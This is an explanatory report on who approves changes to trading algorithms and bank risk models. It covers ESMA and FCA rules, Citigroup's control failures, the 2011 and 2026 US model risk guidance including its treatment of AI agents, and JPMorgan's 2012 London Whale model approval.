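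ESMA says that when a firm uses someone else's algorithm, the contract should let the firm suspend or terminate algorithmic trading without the provider's consent. Such a clause would be equally useful to a company that rents an AI agent from a vendor.

### Which changes need approval

Naming an approver helps only if the firm sends changes to that person. ESMA defines a material change as one that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, system or strategy. It suggests retesting after a firm moves an algorithm into a new market, changes the thresholds of its risk controls or retrains a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody tested. Similarly, a retailer that raises its refund limit by $10 at a time can end up with a large increase that nobody tested.

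The 2005 change to Power Peg was material by ESMA's definition because it removed the function's only stated stopping point. An engineer might understandably have disagreed, since the code wasn't in use. The person making a change often decides whether it needs approval, and may sincerely believe that it doesn't.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Most had a clear definition of a material change, but some hadn't documented one. Some firms had a senior manager approve every change, however minor, which avoids having to decide what is material but gives the approver more work. Others checked afterwards for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Checking afterwards seems the better use of a senior manager's time, as long as someone outside the trading desk does it.

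### Citigroup's 985 limit changes

At Citigroup's London trading company, a rule required approval for changes, but the people making them didn't know about it. One of its systems quoted prices to clients automatically, and a risk and compliance council had to approve changes to its limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum value about 985 times without asking the council, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises large banks and investment firms in Britain.)

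That is more than three changes per trading day, and the council could hardly have examined each one carefully. But only 31 were increases, about two a month, and the council could have reviewed those. Citigroup could have let traders lower the limit freely and had the software block any increase until the council approved it. Traders who didn't know about the rule would then have learned of it when the software blocked an increase.

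Another of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. In March 2020, when Covid made markets volatile, the desk that ran the control raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years.

The checks failed again in May 2021, after the business asked technology staff to switch off some duplicate controls. Because of a bug, this also disabled a check for repeated orders. One customer order then generated more than a million smaller ones, at about 600 per second, before staff cancelled it. The risk teams got no warning because the disabled check was supposed to produce it. As at Knight, the request was reasonable, but the installed software did something nobody had asked for.

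A year later, on 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating a basket worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked past them. The desk had no absolute limit on the total value of a basket, although its New York counterpart had had one for about nine years. According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. They later suspended many of the remaining orders, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

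The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. Two teams outside the trader's desk were supposed to be watching, but neither intervened before the trader cancelled. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't escalate 284 alerts. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 warnings, and its email about the problem went out 20 minutes after the cancellation. The PRA fined the company £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

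Whoever approved the order system for use in London could have asked why it lacked the limit in place in New York, although nobody who approves algorithms could have caught the typing mistake that morning.

### Does a named approver prevent failures?

There is little direct evidence on whether the rules reduce failures. The FCA's 2025 review and ESMA's briefing assess whether firms follow the rules, and neither gives failure rates. The FCA found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls on orders, and that firms' self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review. It also found compliance staff who knew too little about algorithms to challenge traders, and firms where it was unclear who owned a control. It asked two of the ten for formal attestations (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). ESMA's briefing followed a 2024 EU-wide exercise, which found that firms'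 practices on pre-trade controls were "often divergent and not always robust".

The enforcement cases are better evidence for automatic limits and second checks than for a named approver. The SEC believed that a double-check could have saved Knight, and the PRA believed that either of two missing limits could have stopped Citigroup's trade. Both regulators were judging in hindsight, and only firms that had failed. An approver who turns down a dangerous algorithm doesn't generate an enforcement notice, so the cases probably understate what approvers achieve.

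Regulators could find out more from records firms already have to keep. Article 5(7) requires firms to record who approved each material change. A regulator could match these names with later incidents to see whether changes approved by risk departments are followed by fewer incidents than changes approved by trading desks. It would have to allow for the possibility that firms send their riskiest algorithms to the most independent approvers.

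## Model risk management in banks, 2011 to 2026

The EU makes trading firms name the person who authorises an algorithm, but that person can be the head of the trading desk. In 2011, American bank supervisors instead let each bank decide who approves its models, but spelled out who should be able to challenge a model or restrict its use. Their guidance covered the models that banks use to score borrowers, value investments and measure risk. On 17 April 2026, they replaced it with a shorter text that is less specific on these points and doesn't cover AI agents.

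### Who did what under the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn data into estimates. The inputs can consist entirely of expert judgment, as long as the output is quantitative.

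A bank can lose money because a model contains an error, or because the bank uses a sound model for something its designers never intended, such as applying a mortgage model to business loans. The agencies counted both as "model risk", so a bank had to manage new uses of its models as well as errors in them.

The guidance divided the work between several groups:

- Model owners sit in the business unit that uses the model and answer for its use and performance. They make sure it has been through validation and approval, and they report new or changed models.
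- Developers build, test and document the model.
- Validators check that it works as intended. They should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict.
- Control staff manage the validation process and monitor limits on models. They "should have the authority to restrict the use of models".
- Internal auditors check whether everyone else followed the policy. An auditor who helps with validation shouldn't also assess the overall framework.

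Banks were supposed to validate a model before first using it, and to validate riskier models more thoroughly. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to forbid the model's use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until someone fixed the deficiencies. If nobody could fix them, the bank was to reject the model. Banks also had to validate material changes before they went live and review each model at least once a year.

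The control staff's power to restrict a model is the strongest decision right in the guidance. It lets someone outside the business unit reduce a model's authority without first persuading the model's owner. The guidance is less specific about who approves a model. It refers to "appropriate validation and approval processes" and leaves the rest to each bank's policy, so a business manager could give the final approval as long as control staff could still restrict the model afterward.

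The process is weakest at the start because it relies on the model's owner, who gains from wider use, to report changes. The guidance partly remedies this with an inventory that lists each model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, and the people responsible for developing and validating it. Auditors check that the inventory is accurate, so they could discover that a model approved for one purpose is now used for another, though possibly months after the change.

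### Effective challenge

The guidance centers on "effective challenge", which the agencies described in 2011 as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The agencies said it depended on incentives, competence, and influence. The conditions in the 2026 text are nearly the same: expertise, independence, and organizational standing.

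Under the 2011 guidance, a validator's competence was supposed to cover the line of business as well as the modelling techniques. Otherwise, a statistician who has never worked in a payments department may confirm that a fraud score is accurate without noticing that criminals can split a large invoice into several small ones.

The two texts differ most on the second part. In 2011 the agencies wrote about incentives, and treated separation from the developers, pay and culture as ways to get them right. Separation alone may not be enough, since a validator in a separate department may still share in a launch bonus. The 2026 definition calls for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" but says less about how to achieve it. Elsewhere the new text mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups.

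Standing, or influence, determines whether a good objection changes anything. The 2011 guidance suggested an unusually practical test of influence, which was to count the recorded cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or its use. The British change advisory boards that approved every major change for a year might have had trouble finding even one comparable case.

The 2011 text also warns that a model's users, who know the business and often find real faults, are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". A trader who would complain about a model that overstates a position's risk may keep quiet about one that understates it. The agencies advised banks to seek criticism from outside the business line too. In 2026 they kept the point that users offer useful insight but dropped the warning about bias.

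### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017. It later joined the other two agencies in replacing it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

| Provision | 2011 | 2026 |
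|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those the Federal Reserve and OCC supervise, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods with quantitative output | Only "complex" ones; simple arithmetic, rule-based software, and generative and agentic AI are out |
| Force | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |
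| Validators | Generally no role in building or using the model, and no stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective; rigor matters more than structure |
| Use before validation | Possible if validation isn't feasible, or as a temporary exception, with extra controls | Possible in circumstances such as "an urgent business need", with appropriate controls |
| New use of an old model | Verify that the extension is valid | Consider additional analysis and review existing controls |
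| Power to restrict use | Control staff | Nobody in particular |

The $30 billion threshold is a large change, but what it replaced depends on the agency. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, gives the old threshold as $1 billion, a figure from a footnote in the FDIC's version of *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applied "as appropriate" to every bank it supervised. Under the new text, the guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models. The threshold is a rough way to sort risk, since a bank with $5 billion in assets can give a model as much authority as a much larger bank can, and has less capital to absorb a mistake.

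The agencies now state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep their power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" won't bring criticism. So an examiner can't fault a bank merely because its validators report to the head of the business they review, but could if the arrangement led to unsafe lending.

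This probably weakens reviewers inside the bank as well. A risk officer who wanted to delay a profitable model could once tell the business line that the bank's supervisor expected independent validation. Now the officer has to win the argument on its merits, against someone who can point to the model's revenue.

Under the new text, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". Orrick calls this a notable shift, though the old guidance already said that independence "is not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. A board can check on an organization chart who reports to whom before anything goes wrong, although a separate department can still do careless work. To judge rigor, the board needs someone who understands the model and can speak freely about it, a need that separate reporting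 lines were supposed to meet.

Under both the 2011 and 2026 texts, a bank can use a model before validating it. In 2011 the agencies addressed cases where validation wasn't feasible, for instance because there was too little data. They also let control staff grant temporary exceptions, subject to measures such as limits on use and timelines for finishing the validation. Under the 2026 text, a bank can use an unvalidated model to meet "an urgent business need". It should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and decide on controls such as usage limits or closer monitoring. The agencies don't list a deadline for validation among the example controls or specify who decides that a need is urgent.

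Suppose a bank lets an unvalidated system pay out up to $200,000 a day. If validation must be finished within 30 working days, the system can pay out at most $6 million before then. Without a deadline, the business has little reason to hurry the validators once the system is running, and the same daily limit allows $50 million over a year of 250 working days.

The 2026 text doesn't require a new approval when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. It says that "sound practice involves considering additional analysis" of the new use and its limitations, together with a review of existing controls. The 2011 version expected monitoring to verify that any extension was valid, and called for compensating controls if a bank couldn't validate an existing model for a new application. Under the 2026 wording, a bank could consider additional analysis and reasonably decide against it,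 whereas verifying an extension requires a result.

### Why generative and agentic AI are outside it

A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as those used to score loan applicants. For any system it doesn't cover, a bank's own "risk management and governance practices should guide" its choice of controls.

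This exclusion depends on the technology a system uses, regardless of how much authority the system has. An agent that sends money is excluded, even though a statistical model that only advises a loan officer at a large bank is covered. The agent would still be excluded if it were rewritten as fixed rules, because the definition also leaves out rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

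The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said in April that the agencies planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". That request for information was still a plan on 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consulting firm CRA. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) records that in November the agencies extended the deadline for a separate consultation on banks' dealings with outside suppliers, which may matter to banks that rent their AI agents.

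On 4 November, the OCC, acting alone, published a framework for its examiners. The accompanying bulletin is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the government's new term for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This sorts systems better than the April footnote does, because it is based on what they are permitted to do.

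The framework also comes closer to addressing who decides. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record, before deployment and again after a material change, an agent's purpose, the data it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may also name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and give someone "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates".

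Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. It gives examiners a list of things to ask about, and a bank that has considered none of them will have trouble answering. The framework doesn't direct banks to choose an approver from outside the business. The OCC says it prepared the document with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

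State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group published its own list of AI questions and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Many of these banks are presumably far below the $30 billion threshold, so the state list may matter more to them than the federal guidance.

### Was the revision a good idea?

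The best argument for spending less time validating less important models is that validators' time is limited. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models, and each needs four weeks of a validator's time a year. That is 4,000 weeks of work, or about 85 validators working 47 weeks each. If the bank spends half a week on each of the 700 least important models and four weeks on each of the other 300, it needs about 33 validators. It could move some of the remaining 52 to the models that could seriously harm it.

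The 2011 guidance already called materiality "an important consideration" and told banks to adapt the guidance to their size and complexity. But Orrick reports that after 15 years, banks complained that it was being applied more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance didn't require those banks to validate their models every year. The agencies could reasonably conclude that another clarification wouldn't change examiners' habits, but that a shorter text with an explicit promise of no criticism might.

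Banks had lobbied for some of this. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" and for better-informed agency staff, to "alleviate ungrounded concerns about AI use". Trade groups benefit from lighter rules, but the association may still be right about the burden of strict ones. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a column in American Banker, says that the old guidance dealt with the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. For example, if validating a better fraud detector takes too long, customers lose money in the meantime.

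The main objection to the change is that the agencies put nothing in place of the 2011 guidance for large language models. Another American Banker column, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, makes this objection, though it accepts that the guidance fitted these models badly and that removing it for them made sense. It asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". Under the 2011 guidance, a bank with a proper inventory could have done that for its models.

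The column's claim that the old guidance protected the economy for 15 years is harder to accept. JPMorgan approved a badly flawed risk model in early 2012, less than a year after the guidance came out, so having good rules was not enough. Neither version of the guidance includes figures on how often validation catches a dangerous model. The agencies justified the revision by citing "supervisory experience and industry feedback", which may be sound, but outsiders can't check it.

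Agents are still supervised, even though the guidance leaves them out. Regulators scrutinise AI in routine bank examinations, as Quartz (2026) reported in June, and laws on lending and consumer protection apply whatever software a bank uses. Some politicians want more supervision. State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

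On balance, the proportionality argument supports doing less work on unimportant models, but not removing the control staff's power to restrict important ones. That power imposes almost no burden until somebody uses it.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have kept AI within their model risk rules or proposed rules specifically for it. In Britain, the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover AI systems that the 2011 American definition would have missed. The Bank of England also asks each bank to make a suitable senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework.

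That responsibility has consequences because of the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to British banks since 2016. Regulators approve the people in the most senior jobs, and the bank records what each is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that person's area, regulators can penalise the person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The senior manager doesn't have to approve each model, and in a large bank couldn't, but has a personal reason to make sure somebody competent does. The text of SR 26-2 doesn't give an American chief risk officer that reason.

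Canada's banking supervisor published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated banks and insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. It also distinguishes the people who own, develop, review and approve a model, so approval is a separate role and not an optional part of a bank's policy.

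The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The draft covers generative AI and AI agents at all financial institutions. Firms would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on the AI. The reliance rating comes close to measuring the AI's authority.

### A payments agent under the two American texts

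Suppose a large bank has an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices and recommends which to pay. A clerk approves each payment. The head of payments now wants the agent to pay invoices of up to $10,000 by itself.

Under the 2011 guidance, the bank would first have had to decide whether the agent was a model. If the agent produced a score, such as the probability that an invoice was genuine, it probably was. If it only wrote "pay this one", it fell outside the definition, although a footnote still called for "a rigorous control process" for such methods. A cautious bank would have treated the agent as a model in both cases.

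The head of payments, as the model's owner, would then be responsible for reporting the change, but could be tempted not to. The agent's recommendations would be the same as before, which would make it easy to argue that the model hadn't changed. Removing the clerk is still a new use of the model, because the recommendations had been safe partly due to the clerk's ability to reject them. Validators with no stake in the project would have to assess that new use.

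Their best evidence would be the clerks' rejections. The 2011 guidance directed banks to track how often staff overrode a model and whether the overrides improved the results. If clerks had rejected 3% of recommendations and were usually right, the agent wasn't ready to make payments on its own. Orrick lists this analysis among the details missing from the 2026 text. A bank that stops tracking overrides will find it hard to judge the next expansion of the agent's authority.

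Control staff could then cap the agent at $1,000, or keep the clerk for new suppliers, without the consent of the head of payments. Whoever had approval authority under the bank's policy would also have to agree to the expansion. Internal audit would not take part in the decision, but would check later that the agent stayed within its limits. In practice, the expansion needed the support of at least one group outside the payments department, and another outside group could limit it.

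The 2026 guidance doesn't require anyone in particular to approve the change, because it doesn't cover the agent. The bank's own policies determine who must approve it, and they could let the head of payments do so alone. If the agent uses an older machine-learning model to score invoices for fraud, the guidance still covers that model. The bank would then validate the score under SR 26-2 and set its own rules for when the agent may act on it.

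Moving from recommendation to payment clearly transfers agency to the AI system, which would point to a higher risk rating under the November framework. An OCC examiner might ask harder questions about who approved the change, who watches the agent and who can suspend it, and "the head of payments" would be an answer to all three.

SR 26-2 leaves the bank free to set a stricter rule for itself. The bank's policy could let the risk department restrict any system that moves money, whether or not it counts as a model under the guidance, and could put an end date on every exception. The head of payments would then have to ask someone else before ending the clerk's checks.

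## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and studies of incentives in bank models

JPMorgan Chase had a separate group of model reviewers, much as the 2011 guidance recommended, and a new risk model needed their approval. In January 2012 they approved one for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which had just gone over its risk limit. The office's measured risk fell by about half, but by December its trades had lost $6.2 billion.

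The model, which wasn't an AI system and never placed trades, produced a risk figure that the bank compared with a limit. Traders who stayed under the limit didn't have to ask anyone for a higher one. A model that produced lower figures therefore expanded the traders' authority, even though the limit stayed the same.

Two investigations covered the approval. The bank's own Management Task Force published a report of about 130 pages in January 2013. In March, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report of about 300 pages, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, named after the "London Whale", the press's nickname for the trader Bruno Iksil. When the bank released its report, it noted in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) that regulators and others "may have a different view of the facts". The subcommittee later disagreed with the bank about the reasons for the new model.

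### The office and its limit

The Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out, mostly in safe bonds. It also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. The portfolio was meant to offset some of the bank's losses if borrowers defaulted.

In December 2011 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief financial officer told the office to shrink this portfolio, because new rules would soon require more capital against it. Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, describe the conflicting demands on the traders, who also had to keep trading costs down and preserve the chance to profit from unexpected bankruptcies. Iksil responded by buying more insurance on risky companies and selling insurance on safer ones to pay for part of it, which made the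 portfolio much bigger.

The relevant limit was on value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose over a fixed period at a given confidence level. If a bank's one-day VaR is $95 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

In mid-January the office exceeded its $95 million limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. According to the Senate subcommittee, Dimon and Ina Drew, who ran the office, then approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million, due to expire on 31 January. The request they approved mentioned that a forthcoming model would cut the office's figure by 44%.

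### How the bank approved the model

The office had started work on the model in 2011. The model's developer worked in the office and, according to the task force, reported to the trader who had requested the model. The developer had never built a VaR model and asked for more support than the office provided.

The bank's Model Review Group, which was outside the office, examined the model. Staff in the office pressed the group to finish quickly, and one email printed by the subcommittee urged colleagues to keep up the pressure. On 30 January, a day before the temporary limit expired, the reviewers let the office start using the model.

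The reviewers knew that staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets, which they described as "error prone". They approved it anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process. The task force found that the reviewers had no basis for thinking the office could do this in time, and that nobody checked whether it had. An expiry date would have prevented the approval from becoming unconditional.

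The reviewers also didn't compare the new model's results with the old model's, because they assumed the new model was more accurate since it was more sophisticated. This was weak reasoning, because the two models' results for the same portfolio differed by a factor of two. At least one model had to be badly wrong, and it would have been useful to find out which.

They could have found out by back-testing, which means checking a model's past estimates against actual gains and losses, but the reviewers asked for only a limited back-test. Suppose daily results follow a normal distribution and the new model reported half the true VaR. Losses would then exceed the reported figure on about 20% of days instead of 5%, or about 12 of 60 trading days instead of three. A reviewer who rejected any model with seven or more such days out of 60 would catch this one about 97% of the time and wrongly reject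 an accurate one about 3% of the time. If instead the old model had been reporting double the true VaR, losses would almost never have exceeded its figure.

A real back-test would have been less clear, because some of the office's derivatives traded so rarely that their recorded prices stayed the same for days. This made the derivatives look less volatile than they were, so a test using those prices would have missed part of the risk. Three months of data would still have been enough to raise the question.

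### The formula error

On 10 May 2012 the bank announced that it had gone back to the old model. Staff found the most serious mistake in the new model only after that announcement. Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) reports that a spreadsheet formula had lowered the office's VaR.

The formula measured how much certain rates had changed, including estimates of how likely companies were to default. It was meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct answer was

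0.2 / 2.1 ≈ 9.5%

and the spreadsheet gave

0.2 / 4.2 ≈ 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every change it measured. Smaller changes make the market look calmer, which lowers the VaR.

The task force couldn't establish how much the error lowered VaR, whether it affected every instrument, or when it entered the spreadsheet. The error and the fall in measured risk both involve a factor of two, but that doesn't show that the error explains the whole fall. Staff often changed formulas and code, with few controls. If somebody introduced the error in February, even an excellent review in January would have missed it.

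In that case the reviewers erred by approving a process that made such errors likely and hard to detect. The employee who ran the model also reported to its developer, so anyone in that job who noticed a mistake would have had to raise it with the person who made it.

### Two explanations for the new model

According to the bank, the office had legitimate reasons to replace the old model, because new capital rules were coming and both the new model's developer and the trader who commissioned it thought the old one overstated risk. The task force accepted that the review was poor and that pressure from the office may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws. It treated the episode mainly as a failure of competence and control. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), an earlier set of slides, described the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" in early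 2012 as poor.

The subcommittee put more weight on motive. It cited emails in which staff discussed the new model as a way to get back under the limit, and saw the change as part of a wider pattern of playing down risk. It also criticised the OCC, the bank's main supervisor. The bank had disclosed the breaches and the expected drop in VaR in its routine reports to the OCC, but the OCC didn't ask about either.

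The bank and the subcommittee each had a stake in their conclusions. The bank faced lawsuits and regulators, and would rather admit to carelessness than to manipulation. The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, had helped write the law that restricts banks from trading on their own account, and the case was a good argument for enforcing it strictly.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Work on the model began well before the breach, which supports the bank's explanation of why the office wanted a new model. The subcommittee's explanation of the hurry also has support, because the approval came a day before the temporary limit expired. People who sincerely believe a model overstates risk are less inclined to check a replacement that gives the answer they expected. So the office could have produced the same result without anyone intending to deceive the reviewers.

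### What the approval caused

In April 2012 the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. After going back to the old model, it corrected this to $129 million. If the two models differed by the same ratio throughout, then a limit of $95 million under the new model allowed as much risk as a limit of

95 × 129/67 ≈ $183 million

under the old one. The reviewers had nearly doubled the traders' limit without being asked to consider whether $183 million was a sensible figure. Someone with authority over the limit needed to decide that separately, or to reset the limit when the model changed.

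The net amount of debt the portfolio insured tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion. Under the old model, the office would have been well over its limit for much of that time. Its traders would have had to stop or keep asking senior managers to raise the limit.

But the approval didn't create the trading strategy, and the bank might well have lost most of the money without the approval. Dimon and Drew had already agreed to one increase in the bank's limit and could have agreed to another. The office also ignored other warnings. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of its risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012. In February, another measure projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage".

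One limit did lead Drew to stop the trading, on 23 March, the same day Drew learned that the portfolio had exceeded it. The limit capped how much the portfolio could lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, widened by a tenth. By that day the positions were so large that other investors knew about them and traded against the bank as it tried to sell. Zeissler and colleagues put the losses at just over $1 billion by 13 April, so more than four-fifths of the eventual $6.2 billion came later, while the bank was getting out of the positions.

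The traders had also hidden some of the early losses. From January they valued their positions at the favorable end of the range of market prices, which later led the bank to cut its first-quarter revenue by $660 million. Two groups, one inside the office and one outside, checked these valuations, and neither objected. Even an accurate VaR model wouldn't have revealed the hidden losses, because VaR is an estimate of possible losses, not a check on whether traders have reported actual ones.

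The main effect of approving the new model was probably to stop the warnings that had reached the chief executive. In January, Dimon had to agree personally to let the bank exceed its VaR limit. Once the new model was running, the traders could take more risk without approval at that level. If Dimon had needed to approve an increase every fortnight, he might still have agreed each time, but he would have had several chances to ask why the portfolio was growing when the instruction had been to shrink it.

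### Do banks with more to gain report less risk?

JPMorgan is one bank, chosen because it lost a lot of money. Economists have compared many banks to find out whether incentives regularly affect risk models. They mostly use the fact that banks must hold capital in proportion to risks they measure themselves. Regulators depend on these measurements because banks are too complex for regulators to do their own analyses (Houben, 2018, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*). A low estimate lets a bank hold less capital, so banks that are short of capital gain most from one.

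#### Breaches of reported trading risk

If a bank reports too low a VaR, its losses will exceed that VaR too often. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether such breaches increased in the quarter after a bank's capital fell, using fewer than 20 large banks in North America and Europe from 2002 to 2012. In the first draft (2014), a fall of one standard deviation in capital led to three times as many breaches. The published abstract reports "substantially more". The effect was larger at banks with bigger trading operations and when the financial system was under stress. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) concludes that banks' figures are least informative when people most need them.

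The rules of the time did penalise breaches. In simplified form, a bank's capital requirement for trading was

requirement = *k* × reported VaR

where regulators set *k* at 3 for banks with up to four breaches in the past 250 trading days, 3.4 for banks with five, and 4 for banks with ten or more. The VaR here was at 99% confidence, so an accurate model would have two or three breaches a year.

If a bank underreports its VaR by 12% and its results follow a normal distribution, it will have about five breaches a year, and the higher *k* will almost exactly cancel its gain. The same is true if it underreports by 25% and has about ten breaches. On average, then, the penalty is about right. But the bank benefits immediately and is penalized only after the breaches. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) studies the same trade-off, between lower capital requirements beforehand and higher penalties afterwards.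 For a bank that urgently needs capital this quarter, the delay makes underreporting effectively a loan. Also, *k* never rises above 4, so a bank that reported half its true VaR would still gain unless its supervisor intervened.

Begley and colleagues used a jump in these incentives to test whether saving capital was the motive, and found support for it. Their main result has another possible explanation. Capital tends to fall when markets become volatile, and a model based on calmer months will then produce more breaches even if everyone is honest. The jump in the rules helps separate the two explanations, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few banks and breaches were so rare.

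#### Different estimates for the same loan

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoid much of this problem by studying syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one company. Each bank estimates the loan's risk separately. Because the borrower's true risk of default is the same for every bank, a consistent difference between their estimates has to come from the banks.

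Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The result held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so permanent differences in optimism between banks can't fully explain it. Their study seems to me the most cleanly designed of the four, because market turmoil affects every lender in a loan syndicate.

The study also has limits. Syndicated loans go to large companies, and banks probably have more freedom to shade their estimates for small borrowers whom no other bank is assessing. Banks can also disagree honestly, for instance because one estimates risk over the next year and another over a whole economic cycle. And a study of reported estimates can't show whether someone deliberately lowered an estimate or whether a bank short of capital stopped questioning its optimistic models.

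#### German loans under the bank's own models

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied loans in Germany, where banks began in 2007 to use their own models to set capital requirements for lending. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a while the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under standard requirements it couldn't influence. This let the researchers compare the two.

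In a working-paper version, they found that banks' models underpredicted actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than the others, yet required less capital. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the people who priced the loans knew about risks that the official estimates left out.

The timing is a weakness because the reform began just before the financial crisis, when defaults exceeded almost everyone's forecasts. The comparison with loans under the standard requirements partly addresses this, but banks had some say in which loans moved first, and those loans may have been more exposed to the crisis.

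Supervisors had approved the German banks' models before the banks could use them for this purpose. So at least one outside reviewer, and usually the bank's own validators, failed to stop the bias.

### The standing of risk managers

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tried to measure whether stronger reviewers reduce the damage when incentives bias models. They built an index covering just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned more relative to the chief executive. The experience and activity of the board's risk committee also counted.

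Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower risk the next. The index measures something close to influence, one of the conditions for effective challenge.

Banks choose their own risk officers, so a cautious board might appoint a powerful one and also avoid risky loans. Powerful risk officers and fewer risky loans would then go together even if the officers made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem, but fully removing it would require something close to an experiment.

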